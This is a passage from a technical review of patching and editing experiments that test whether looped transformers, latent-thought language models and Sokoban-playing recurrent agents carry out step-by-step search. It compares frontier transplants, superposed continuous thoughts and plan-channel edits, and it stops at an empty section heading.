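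The main weakness is that all of these results come from one trained model. The three repetitions used different questions and donors but the same weights. At pass 6, two of the repetitions yielded no usable pairs because the selected frontier was already the end of the chain. In the third, no patch redirected the answer.

### The number of hops per pass

The predicted state after a patch depends on how many steps the model advances in one pass, which can differ between models of the same design. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained 12 looped transformers on graph walks of up to eight hops, with eight passes per walk. The models differed only in their random starting weights and training data order. On eight-hop walks around ten-node cycles, the output of five models advanced one node per pass. In two others, it advanced two nodes per pass, reached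 the answer early and stayed there. In another, it advanced by one, two, two, one and one nodes in successive passes. In two more, it jumped seven or eight nodes at once, skipping most of the walk.

These numbers describe the most common output across all test walks, so they can't show whether one model also changes its pace from walk to walk. They do show that the architecture and training budget aren't enough to predict the frontier. Eight hops in eight passes require one hop per pass, and by the rule Zhang and colleagues found, the models should not have gone faster. The training signal may explain the exception, since Zhang and colleagues' models had to answer at every position and these had to produce only the final node.

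Training also affects how many hops a model makes per pass when it chains stored facts. Massoli and colleagues retrained Kohli and colleagues' design with either six passes in every batch or a randomly varying number. At the same stage of training, the models trained with six passes solved 13-hop chains in six passes, while the others needed seven.

Wu and colleagues then showed that the state entering a pass can determine how far that pass moves the output. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained linear maps to adjust its state after it had reached the answer to an eight-hop question, just before one extra pass. With one map, the extra pass moved the output one node further in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without a map. With another, it moved the output two nodes further in 98.2% of cases.

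The maps show what the block can do when given a suitable state. Wu and colleagues trained the maps for this purpose, so the results don't show that the model normally switches its pace in the same way. The control also weakens with repeated use. Applying the one-hop map twice gave the correct node in 93.6% of cases, but accuracy fell below 60% on the third use and to about 10%, the chance level for ten nodes, on the eighth.

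In a patching experiment, the donor's state may therefore encode how fast its walk was moving as well as its current node. If a patched walk arrives one node past the predicted node, the experimenter should check whether the donor was moving faster before treating the result as an error.

### Donors with a different continuation

The cycle task did not settle whether a model can combine the donor's current state with a next step that only the base run has. Two other groups found clearer evidence that it can.

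*Beyond the Training Horizon* reports such tests on looped transformers that follow relations between entities. The two designs tested had learned to store their progress differently. In the first, the current entity stays at a fixed marker at the end of the prompt, while attention moves along the list of relations. Replacing the state at the marker with the one from a donor run made the model apply the base run's next relation to the donor's entity. The patch worked with high accuracy even at hops beyond those in training.

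The second design follows Kohli and colleagues and stores each entity at the position of the relation that led to it. One test used donors with the same relations as the base run. On 14-hop chains, three hops longer than any in training, patching the entity at position 5 changed the next entity to the predicted one in 90.6% of 64 cases, and the final answer in 73.4%. Another test copied an entity from position 2 in the donor to position 12 in the base run. At position 13, the entity given by the base run's own next relation had an average probability of 0.336, compared with 0.037 for the entity that had followed in the donor, so most of the probability went to neither.

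In the same experiments, the model could use an entity it had just computed for the next hop, but often couldn't use the same entity a few passes later. In one test, the model's output layer could still identify the older state's entity in 96.9% of cases, yet the score for the next hop fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a single fixed direction to the older state raised the score to 0.698, and subtracting that direction from a fresh state reduced it to 0.031. A donor can therefore contain the right entity and still fail to redirect the walk because its state is too old, which a probe can't detect.

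As found earlier, a relation's later state makes the model skip that relation in the first design. This effect also depends on one direction. At the 14th hop, patching in the later state lowered the share of correct hops to 9.4%. Adding the direction restored it to 93.8%, the level without a patch, while a random direction of the same length had no effect.

Wu and colleagues separated the place where the model looks from what it finds there. Attention works in two parts: a pattern that determines how strongly each position contributes, and the content stored at those positions. Suppose the donor run is at node C, and its graph has a link from C to D. The base run is at A, which links to B, and its graph also contains a link from C to E. The two patches should then have different effects:

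| What the patch transfers | Predicted answer | Three small graph models | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern only | E | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| Result of the attention step | D | 80.9% | 93.8% |

With the donor's pattern, the model looks up C but reads the link in the base run's own graph, so it answers E. With the donor's result, it receives D, which the donor has already retrieved. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model with 2.6 billion parameters, on written descriptions of letters passing from one holder to the next. The experiment therefore tests a model well above the size of very small networks, but only on an artificial task.

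This test may succeed where Sesodia and colleagues' donors with a different cycle mostly failed because it transfers less. Sesodia and colleagues replaced the whole state at two positions, including anything the donor had already retrieved, whereas patching an attention pattern leaves the base run's content in place. Wu and colleagues also arranged the two prompts so that matching nodes occupied matching positions, so a reference to a place in the prompt remained valid. However, they chose graph models whose outputs had shown both one-hop and two-hop steps, included only pairs that the model read correctly before the patch, and followed the graph walk for only one hop after it.

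A separate patch transferred attention patterns between the runs with the one-hop and two-hop maps. Putting the two-hop pattern into the one-hop run raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%, and the reverse patch raised the share of one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. Attention patterns therefore account for much, but not all, of the difference in pace.

### What a chain cannot test

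If a patch redirects the model to a new state that the algorithm correctly predicts, this is evidence that the model applies the right rule to whatever state it holds. Even on a chain, the test fails where different states lead to the same next state. *Beyond the Training Horizon* includes a task in which each step multiplies the current number by an input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If the input is 10, then 3 and 8 both lead to 31. A model can use such overlaps to avoid tracking every number. Some models solved long versions of this task even though probes could barely recover the early numbers.

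A chain also never requires the model to hold more than one current node. A network that can only follow one link at a time could pass every test described so far and still be unable to run breadth-first search, which has to expand several nodes together and track which ones it has visited. If a patch adds a second node to the frontier of a graph search, the old branch should continue alongside the new one, whereas a patch on a chain replaces the only current node.

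A chain also has no competing routes. In a graph, a patched-in node may lead to a place that the original search reaches sooner, and the network should then keep the earlier arrival. A network that always followed the latest change would get this wrong, but on a chain it would behave exactly like one that compares routes.

An entity's name has no size, so the correct entity nine hops after a patch is as definite as the one after the first hop. A change in value, however, would shrink to 39% of its original size over nine moves with γ = 0.9, and it would disappear wherever another action was better. Testing for value iteration therefore requires a task in which the network has to compare possible moves, such as solving a maze.

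## Patches on graph frontiers in transformers

In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang report the most direct patching experiment on branching graphs. They trained five versions of a four-layer transformer from random weights. Each prompt lists the edges of a graph in shuffled order, names a root, and gives two candidate nodes, only one of which can be reached from the root. The training questions needed three to six hops, and the harder test questions needed seven to twelve.

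Two of the versions reason in latent vectors, feeding the model's output vector back in as the next input instead of writing a word. Both produce six such vectors before answering. The full-latent model can still read the prompt when it answers, whereas the bottleneck model can read only the six vectors. The pause-token model also gets six extra positions, but each receives the same learned input, so no output vector passes from one position to the next. Of the other two versions, one answers directly and the other writes out a proof first.

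### A triangle over depth and time

The donor graph is the base graph with the destinations of two edges at depth d swapped, so that the root connects to the other candidate. Cheng and Zhang replaced the base run's vector t with the donor's, kept the base run's stored prompt, and let the model recompute the later vectors and answer.

If the model searches forward from the root, one hop per vector, a transplant should change the answer only once the search has crossed the exchanged edge. The predicted answers therefore form a triangle, with A for the base run's answer and B for the donor's:

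| Exchanged edge | Vector 1 | Vector 2 | Vector 3 | Vector 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | B | B | B | B |
| 2nd | A | B | B | B |
| 3rd | A | A | B | B |
| 4th | A | A | A | B |

Other procedures would produce different tables. If the vectors carried only a finished answer, every cell would be B. If the model searched backward from the candidates, it would cross the deepest edges first, so the bottom row would turn to B earliest.

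On eight-hop questions, the triangle was clear in the bottleneck model, less clear in the full-latent model and absent in the pause-token model. The full-latent model can still read the prompt and unpatched earlier steps when it answers, so an old copy of the state may override the patched one. Its weaker pattern therefore need not mean a weaker search. The pause-token model is a weak control because it passes no vector between steps for a transplant to replace.

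In a separate set of eight-hop pairs with the exchange at depth 4, patching raised the share of donor answers by up to 69.9 percentage points over the unpatched baseline. With only two candidates, a model whose state was only destroyed by the patch would answer at random and give the donor's answer about half the time. Random answers can't explain a rise of almost 70 points, but they could explain smaller effects elsewhere in the triangle.

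Cheng and Zhang then looked for the parts of the bottleneck model responsible for this behavior. They replaced its 16 attention heads and four feed-forward blocks one at a time with their average activations, stopping when any further replacement would have changed too many answers. Eight components remained. On new questions of seven to twelve hops, this circuit chose the same candidate as the full model in 90.9% of cases, compared with 55.8% for eight random components. In the transplant experiment, its peak rise was 63.9 points, so it also preserved most of the patch's effect.

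One head in the last layer appears to follow the edges. Attention compares a query with a key at each position and returns the values stored where they match. For a premise "A is B", changing A affected the answer mainly through this head's keys, and changing B mainly through its values. The head therefore finds an edge by its starting node and returns its end node, which is the basic operation of a forward search.

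### More than one hop per step

Six vectors can't cover twelve hops at one hop each, so a forward search that solves the longest questions must average at least two hops per vector. Cheng and Zhang call this a "soft" loop. Their second piece of evidence is that the bottleneck model kept its accuracy with five or seven vectors instead of the six used in training, while the full-latent model did worse with five and the pause-token model did worse with seven. However, the bottleneck model would also tolerate a missing vector if its search usually finished early, regardless of how many hops each vector covered.

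The model may also compute some hops before the first latent vector. When the researchers gave the circuit's last-layer heads queries from a run that started at the other chain's root, the model's preference for the correct candidate fell. It also fell when they supplied candidate keys from a graph with the two endpoints swapped. Making both changes together restored the preference. So the candidates' positions in the prompt already carry some information about which chain they belong to, and the latent vectors may only need to get far enough along the chain to match it.

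### A whole frontier or one branch

The triangle shows that the model's state depends on deeper edges at later steps, but not how many branches the state holds. In Cheng and Zhang's procedure for generating long questions, each candidate sits at the end of its own chain. Other nodes hang off the two chains as dead ends, with no edges leading back. Only one route decides the answer, so a model that followed only this route would produce the same triangle as one that expanded the whole frontier.

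Such a model would need some way to pick the right branch. One possible cue in the generated graphs is that every chain node after the root has exactly one incoming edge, while the dead-end nodes often have several. The latent models probably don't depend on this cue, because their accuracy barely changed when the researchers altered the numbers of edges at the root's neighbours. Ruling out this shortcut, even if correct, wouldn't be evidence that the models represent a full frontier.

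Decoding the intermediate sets after the patch could settle the matter. Suppose the base graph has these edges:

- r → a1 → a2 → a3 → A
- s → b1 → b2 → b3 → B
- r → u1 → u2 → u3, a2 → p and b2 → q, which are dead ends

In the donor graph, a1 leads to b2 and b1 leads to a2. The experimenter transplants the state that holds the nodes two hops from r:

| Hops from r | Base run | Patched run, whole frontier | Patched run, one branch |
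|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a2, u2 | b2, u2 | b2 |
| 3 | a3, p, u3 | b3, q, u3 | b3 |
| 4 | A | B | B |

Both patched runs end at B and can be distinguished only at the third hop. There, u3 should appear if the untouched branch survives, q should appear if the model expands the patched-in node along all its edges, and p should be gone. The order of the decoded nodes would also show how many hops each vector covers and whether the model passes through b3 at all, which matters because B is also the donor's answer. Massoli and colleagues decoded the later entities after the patch in the same way on chains.

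Cheng and Zhang report one intermediate measurement. Between the second and third vectors, they replaced the edge-following head's output with its output from a run with a different root. When they let the next feed-forward block respond to the patch, both the following step's query and the final answer shifted toward the other root. When they froze that block, the shift was much smaller. The patch therefore changes what the model looks up next, as a continuing search requires, but the shift in the query's direction doesn't show which nodes the query contains.

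### Continuous thoughts as superposed frontiers

The idea that a latent vector holds an entire frontier predates this experiment and arose with Coconut, a method Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024. Coconut trains a language model on written reasoning steps and gradually replaces them with latent vectors, called continuous thoughts. After the first few thoughts, the model assigned probability to several next nodes at once, which Hao and colleagues compared to breadth-first search.

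Zhu and colleagues gave the idea an exact form in *Reasoning by Superposition*. In their two-layer construction, the thought after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × sum of u_v over all nodes v in V_c

where V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the root and u_v is the vector for node v. The node vectors are at right angles to one another, so the sum keeps every node separately readable. Each new thought takes three operations:

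1. The first layer copies the start and end of each edge onto that edge's marker in the prompt.
2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge whose start is in V_c and adds the edge's end to the sum.
3. A feed-forward block removes nodes whose weight is below a threshold and gives the rest equal weight.

Under these rules, adding a node to the thought should make its successors appear in the next thought. A very faint addition should have no effect, because the threshold removes what it produces. Any sufficiently strong addition should have the same full effect. A deleted node other than the root should return one step later, as in any cumulative set.

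In *Reasoning by Superposition*, the evidence from trained models consists of attention weights and similarities between vectors. A two-layer model trained from scratch was nearly perfect on questions of three to four hops, while a 12-layer model that wrote out its steps reached 83%. When the small model produced its second thought, edges from reachable nodes received an average attention score of 0.71, and edges from unreachable nodes 0.03. The paper's construction weights edges from reachable nodes equally, but the trained model gave higher scores to edges from the current frontier (1.00) and edges on the path to the answer (1.72). The thoughts are therefore closer to a weighted frontier than to a uniform set of everything reached so far.

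Training on correct paths might explain the preference for correct edges, so Zhu and colleagues also trained a model with a random frontier node as its target at each stage. This second model learned a similar pattern and solved the task equally well. These results show what the thoughts contain but don't test what happens when a thought changes.

### Interventions on continuous thoughts

Two papers then intervened on Coconut models. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) removed all the thoughts and had the model answer immediately. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) did the same and added a control trained on Coconut's schedule but with fixed pause tokens in place of the recurrent thoughts. The table shows accuracy on graph questions.

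| Model | Starting weights | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut on GPT-2, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | pretrained | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Coconut on GPT-2, Aswal and colleagues | pretrained | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Pause-token control, Aswal and colleagues | pretrained | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Two-layer Coconut, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | random | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12-layer Coconut, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | random | 91.2% | 34.1% |

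Models that started from a pretrained language model didn't need their thoughts. Three larger or newer pretrained models lost at most one percentage point without them. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues decoded the thoughts of these fine-tuned models, the final answer dominated from before the first thought to the end. In a model that wrote out its steps, the correct next node dominated the early steps, and the answer dominated only at the last step. The fine-tuned Coconut model seems to find the answer while reading the prompt and then copy it through the thoughts.

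The models trained from scratch lost most of their accuracy, and their intermediate thoughts gave weight both to the correct next node and to neighbours on wrong branches. However, lost search alone may not explain the size of the drop, because a model that had lost only its search could still guess between two candidates and score about 50%, well above 13.8%. This version of Coconut is trained to name the i-th node on the path after i thoughts, so without any thoughts it may simply be naming an early node.

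Vector width also mattered. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared models of about 15 million parameters. A wide two-layer model scored 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without them, while a narrow 12-layer model scored 72.4% with them and 70.0% without. This fits the construction by Zhu and colleagues, which needs roughly one dimension per node to distinguish the nodes in a sum.

Aswal and colleagues also questioned the readouts. Their Coconut model reproduced the frontier pattern, putting more and more probability on nodes that lead to the target, but so did the pause-token control, which feeds nothing back. A Coconut model trained on a partly shuffled schedule produced the opposite pattern, even though it fed its thoughts back. The pattern thus appears to come from the training schedule rather than from a search that runs through the thoughts.

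They also patched individual positions. They ran the model on a different question, restored activations from the original run at one position, and measured how far the output returned to the original:

recovery = 1 − (distance from the original output after the patch) / (distance without it)

Restoring the prompt positions recovered much of the original output, but restoring the thoughts, even all of them together, recovered almost nothing on graph questions. This is evidence against the thoughts carrying the answer. It is weaker evidence against them carrying a frontier, because the other question comes with a different graph. Even a real frontier would be paired with the wrong edges there, as happened with donors with a different cycle in the looped transformers. Cheng and Zhang's donors avoid most of this problem because the two graphs share all but two edges.

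Another measurement is harder to reconcile with a search, whose frontier should change at every step as it advances. On graph questions, Aswal and colleagues could predict each thought about as well by copying the previous one as by fitting a linear map or a small neural network. Still, amplifying the directions to which the model's error was most sensitive changed answers more often than amplifying random directions. They conclude that thoughts influence answers by degrees instead of being simply used or unused. But the effect appeared only at high amplification, which may push the model into states it never reaches by itself.

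The results disagree largely because they come from different models. Fine-tuned Coconut models can answer from the prompt and mostly do. Small models trained from scratch depend on their thoughts, and the bottleneck model's design forces it to. None of these experiments adds or deletes a single node in a superposed thought and then decodes the next thought, so the central prediction of the construction by Zhu and colleagues remains untested.

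### When a readable thought no longer matters

The timing of such a patch would matter. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied CODI, a method that trains latent thoughts to reproduce the effect of written reasoning on the model's internal state. Their task is a chain of multiplications and additions with remainders. In the two-step version, the model has to compute one intermediate number, which Liang and Pan could decode from all six thoughts.

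They then changed an early input, which corrupted the intermediate number, and restored the correct activations at one position at a time. Restoring the marker just before the first thought recovered up to 100% of the answers. Restoring the first thought recovered about 80%, the second about 70% in earlier layers, and the later thoughts none, even though the number was just as readable there. Patching only a late thought would have suggested that the model ignores its thoughts. In a graph search, a null result at one step is likewise weak evidence until the experimenter has patched the earlier steps.

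On tasks of four or more steps, Liang and Pan could reliably decode only the last one or two intermediate numbers. The sequence of states that a patch is supposed to redirect may therefore exist only in short tasks.

### Backward chaining through ordinary layers

Ordinary transformers don't feed their hidden states back in as input, so a search has to advance through the layers. In 2024, Brinkmann and colleagues worked out how their six-layer model does this. The model receives the shuffled edges of a 16-node binary tree, along with its root and a goal leaf, and writes out the path from the root to the goal. It got 99.7% of 15,000 new trees right.

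The first layer copies the start node of each edge to the position of its end node. In each later layer, an attention head attends to the edge that ends at the current node and copies that edge's start node. Since the search begins at the goal, layer l should retrieve the node l − 1 edges above the goal.

To test this, the researchers used causal scrubbing. This method replaces a component's activation with one from another input, chosen so that the activation should mean the same thing if the hypothesis is correct. Here, the other tree had the same node l − 1 edges above the goal but could differ elsewhere. The score compares prediction errors:

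recovered performance = (scrubbed − random) / (original − random)

"Random" is the error of a model that treats all outputs as equally likely. The score is 1 if scrubbing does not increase the model's error and 0 if it reduces the model to guessing. The score was close to 1 for paths of up to five edges, one fewer than the number of layers.

Causal scrubbing shows that nothing in the head's output matters except the node it is supposed to carry, but it doesn't show that a different node would redirect the search. Testing redirection requires a donor tree with a different node at the same height. After the patch, the next layer should fetch that node's parent in the base tree.

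On longer paths, the first four layers still behaved as predicted, but scrubbing the last two made the model give wrong answers with high confidence. On these paths the model also uses its parallel chains from other nodes, which it stores at token positions it no longer needs. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at these positions after layer 4 with activations from another tree. The patch had no effect on paths of up to four edges, almost no effect at five edges, and a large effect on longer paths, so the model relies on the parallel chains when a path is too long for a single chain.

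This experiment resembles the damage cones in looped transformers more than it resembles a redirection, because the replacement chains have no particular meaning in the base tree. The damage was also incomplete. The last two layers contain a fallback that favours children of the current node that aren't dead ends, which often gives the right move without any search. A patched model that still answers correctly may be using this fallback, so a correct answer isn't enough to conclude that the search survived.

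### Path merging, and path-finding without a frontier

A backward search can branch too when nodes have several parents. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to name the next node on the way to a goal and found that the models use path merging.

They reached this conclusion by working backward from the output. They set each attention weight to zero or to a high value, and kept the connections where this noticeably lowered the score of the model's original prediction. To explain a connection, they replaced a node's name throughout the input with an unused name, or erased a position's location code, and checked whether the connection depended on that name or code. This shows which nodes each merge uses. But these edits change the input, while patching a frontier would mean overwriting one stored set midway through the computation and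 following the change through the remaining merges.

That experiment would test the clear prediction that, under path merging, a change should spread in increasingly large jumps. Ma and Sojoudi's theoretical results concern what a model can represent and learn, so they do not replace patching a trained model.

A model may also find paths without a frontier. *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) studied a two-layer transformer that predicts shortest paths on small undirected graphs. The model places the edges in a space derived from the structure of the whole graph and chooses the next step by distance in that space. Overwriting a supposed frontier in this model should not produce changes that spread in an orderly way, even if its paths are accurate.

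## Changed plans and values in networks that solve Sokoban and mazes

Sokoban requires a choice between routes, unlike a walk along a chain. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The standard boards have four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 playing area. In the usual training setup, the agent gets a reward of 10 for solving a board and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses 0.1 for every move, so shorter solutions score higher.

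In a DRC agent, each of the three stacked layers stores two grids of numbers per channel, a cell state c and a hidden state h, and updates them at each of the three ticks before a move:

- new c = f × c + i × j
- new h = o × tanh(new c)

The four gates f, i, j and o are 3 × 3 convolutions over the encoded board, the hidden state of the layer below, and the layer's own hidden state from the previous tick. The network therefore receives the board again at every tick, but anything it has computed about a route must be carried forward in c and h.

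Making the agent stand still for six moves at the start gives it extra ticks, which raise its solve rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium-difficulty boards and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones. According to *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, agents also often gain time on their own by making redundant moves at the start, despite the cost, and make fewer of them when they get extra ticks. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* concludes that the network very probably runs a search, but doesn't rule out heuristics that look several steps ahead.

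### Plans decoded from unedited runs

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* uses linear probes to look for the plan one square at a time. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also predict "never". Each probe is given only the 32 cell-state numbers at its own square, yet it far outperforms a probe given the raw board. Adding the eight surrounding squares barely helps, so the network stores each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

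The decoded directions, drawn as arrows, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues tracked the arrows over the first ticks of an episode on boards they had designed. Some routes grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several could grow during the same tick. When two routes led to the same target, one later switched to another target. These examples, selected from unedited runs, suggest a bidirectional search but don't show that one arrow causes the next to appear.

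A further experiment measured how long the agent takes to account for distant squares. On each board, a box stands next to a target in the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. The tempting first push puts the near box on its target and permanently blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of the boards, the agent needed no extra time with corridors of length 2, two forced pauses with length 10, and three with length 14. That is about four squares per pause, or a little more than one per tick.

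The growing delay suggests that the relevant information about the far end travels through the corridor rather than through the network's summary of the whole board, which could in principle carry it across at once. The decoded arrows fit this explanation. In the examples shown, they extend backward from the far end, and the first push changes once they reach the entrance.

Bush and colleagues also changed the board during an episode. When they added a wall across a planned route, the decoded plan moved to another route in all five examples shown. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five. They suggest the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching. Value iteration never treats a route as finished, because every backup compares all moves again. A new opening would therefore always raise the values behind it.

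### Adding and suppressing pieces of a plan

To edit a plan, Bush and colleagues used the probes' own weights. If w is the vector by which a probe recognizes the class "down", adding w to the cell state at a square pushes the network toward representing "down" there:

new g(x, y) = g(x, y) + w

The experimenters tested this on boards with a short and a long route to the same result. In 200 boards the routes were for the agent itself, and in another 200 they were for a box. Without an edit, the agent took the short route. The experimenters added the vector for "never" to every square of the short route, and added one arrow at the start of the long route. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent then solved the board by the long route.

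| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors had roughly the same length as the probes' vectors. Their results for the agent's path had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five vectors, so some of them must have worked on many boards. One likely reason is that each board offers only two routes, so anything that disrupts the short one can send the agent down the long one, even if it doesn't represent a plan. The probe vectors still did much better, especially at the third layer.

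The table measures behavior. The evidence that the rest of the internal plan also changed consists of examples. In these examples, four moves after the start, the decoded arrows run along the long route, including squares that the experimenters never edited. The network must have filled in those squares itself, as a search that extends partial routes would.

However, the experimenters held these patches in place across moves. They repeated the "never" vectors at every move, and repeated the arrow until the agent had entered the long route or pushed the box off its starting square. By the fourth move, the network had run 12 ticks under continual editing and had received the agent's new positions as input. A picture taken then can't show whether the route grew outward from the added arrow or appeared all at once.

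Whether the edit needs repeating may also depend on which memory the experimenter changes, the cell state or the hidden state. In a separately trained DRC network, replacing the cell state with its average at the first tick of every move lowered the solve rate by only 21%, whereas doing the same to the hidden state lowered it to zero. If Bush and colleagues' agent works similarly, a single edit to its cell state might leave most of the old plan intact in the hidden state.

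In another test, the only edit was the arrows on the long route, without the "never" vectors. Success fell in both sets of boards, but much more for the agent's path than for box routes. The network therefore seems to extend an added piece of a plan more readily for boxes, while the agent's path seems to depend more on which squares it should avoid. Weak edits did little, and very strong ones failed, probably because they pushed the activations outside their normal range. Editing more squares of the long route helped at low strength and hurt at high strength.

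### Supplying a piece before the search reaches it

Most of these edits force the agent into a worse plan. Another experiment used 200 boards with the blocked-corridor trap. The agent solved none of them without extra time, but it solved the vast majority when it could pause first.

In one version, Bush and colleagues added an arrow for the agent at the corridor entrance, showing it stepping into the corridor. A backward search from the far end would eventually have placed this arrow without the edit. If the network uses the arrow as part of a search, supplying it early should have the same effect as more ticks, just as adding a distant node to a frontier lets a search reach the nodes beyond it sooner. The edit was highly successful at the second layer, and the agent pushed the near box out of the way instead of onto its target.

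This is stronger evidence of propagation than the choice between two routes, because the edit concerns where the agent will walk, while success depends on a different part of the plan, the direction in which the agent pushes the box. The network has to compute the push direction from the edited walking route.

At the third layer, directly editing the box's direction worked better than editing the agent's path, but at the second layer it worked no better than random vectors. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between the two plans at the second layer or just after it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the third layer's output returns to the first at the next tick and they repeated the edit at every tick, so a change made at the third layer should have had further chances to reach the conflict check.

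Their measure was again whether the agent solved the board. Decoding the box's planned direction after each tick would show when the conflict is resolved and whether a single edit is enough.

### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler way to read such plans. In a DRC network with 96 channels across its three layers, many channels each stand for a direction. If a "push right" channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Fifty-nine of the channels hold routes of boxes or the agent, and they call these "path channels".

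To test whether these channels carry the plan from move to move, they erased the channels' stored values and let the network recompute them from the latest board and the other channels. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

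They then edited channels to make the agent take a different next action, and compared the results with edits along probe directions over 10,000 moves:

| What they edited | Share of successful edits |
|---|---|
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

The channels did better than the probes because the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A patch along a probe's direction therefore changes some things that have no effect on the action, and may miss others that do. The agent channels scored low because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was pushing one.

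Two properties of these channels could mislead an experimenter measuring how far a change has spread. Many channels store their map one or two squares away from the matching position on the board, so a change may appear to have moved before the network runs another tick. The network also has separate short-term channels for moves in the next ten or so steps and long-term channels for moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the later move stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed. A patch to that later move could therefore work correctly but have no visible effect in the short-term channels for many moves.

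### From the weights to a prediction

Because the channels have known meanings, the kernels between them can be read as rules. In a "push right" channel, one set of weights extends a route forward from a box by copying activation from each square to its right-hand neighbour, and another extends a route backward from a target by copying activation to the left. Weaker kernels pass activation to the channels for other directions, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue straight. Signals from the board subtract activation at walls and beyond targets.

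If R(x) is the activation for "push right" at position x along a row, the rule is roughly

new R(x) = squash[ s·R(x) + a·R(x − 1) + b·R(x + 1) + turns + board(x) − rivals(x) ]

Here s, a and b are positive weights, "turns" is the input from routes that change direction, "rivals" is the activation for other directions at the same square, and "squash" limits the result. The formula leaves out the gates and merges several redundant channels, but it is specific enough to predict the effect of a patch.

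If an experimenter activates "push right" at one square in the middle of an empty room, one application of the kernels should activate the same channel at the squares to the left and right, but not above or below. Weaker activation may appear in the "up" and "down" channels. The same patch in a "push down" channel should spread up and down instead. If the disturbance were merely spreading through the convolutions, its direction would not be expected to depend on what the patched channel represents.

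The kernels can carry an activation at most three squares per tick, one per layer. On a 20 × 20 board, plan activations had reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target by the first tick of the second move. The stack had run four times by that point, so these kernels could have carried the activations at most 12 squares. The encoder that processes the board can add a head start of a few squares, so the snapshot gives only a rough estimate of speed.

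Taufeeque and colleagues found similar extension kernels in four other training runs. A kernel shows what one group of channels contributes to another, but other contributions may cancel that contribution, and the gates may block it, so a patch is still needed to test the combined effect.

### Negative activations that travel back from a wall

Failed routes provide the most direct test of such a rule. On one large board, a route grew backward from the target to a junction. It continued straight because the straight kernels are stronger than the turning ones, then turned a corner and ran into a wall. The wall produced a strong negative activation, which the same extension kernels carried back along the route. This weakened the plan at the junction, and the other branch grew until it met the route coming from the box.

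Taufeeque and colleagues then changed the activations at the wall from negative to positive, keeping their size. The failed route no longer shrank, and the network tried to connect the box and the target straight through the wall.

They repeated the edit across 512 boards, at places where part of a plan had lost more than half its activation in one step and a neighbouring square had been negative just before. They counted an edit as successful if the plan next to the edited square no longer weakened. Edits succeeded in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower partly because a negative value in those channels can also come from competition with another direction, rather than from a wall.

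This experiment edits one square and measures another, so it does test propagation, but only over one square. Reversing the sign both removes the negative signal and adds a positive one, which the kernels would extend into the neighbouring square. The neighbour might therefore have stayed active even if negative signals played no part in pruning. Setting the wall's activation to zero would separate the two explanations. Placing a negative activation in the middle of a good route would be better still, because the kernels imply the order in which the squares should fade.

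### Competition between directions

A box can move in only one direction at a time, so the network must select one. In the short-term channels, the activation for each direction at a square subtracts from the others, so a small lead grows until one direction remains. The long-term channels don't compete this way, which lets the network keep later moves that would otherwise conflict with the next one.

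Taufeeque and colleagues tested a Sokoban network on a board where a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both routes started with similar activation, but within two moves "down" had suppressed "right". When the researchers set the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active, so those kernels are necessary for the choice on that board. Unlike a patch, which changes only the network's state, this ablation changes the rule that updates the state.

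In another experiment, the researchers did change the state, writing two unfinished routes into the network's starting memory. One route was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each had two squares left before the target. The network completed both and then chose the longer one, which reached the target with more activation because it approached in a straight line. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter route.

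Here the network continued from a plan that the experimenters had written, which is close to the redirection seen in looped transformers. On this single board, the network chose whichever competing route connected first or arrived more strongly, and total length had no effect of its own. In ordinary play, the shorter route usually connects first because all routes grow at a similar speed, so the network seems to prefer short routes without storing their lengths.

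### How far the activations resemble values

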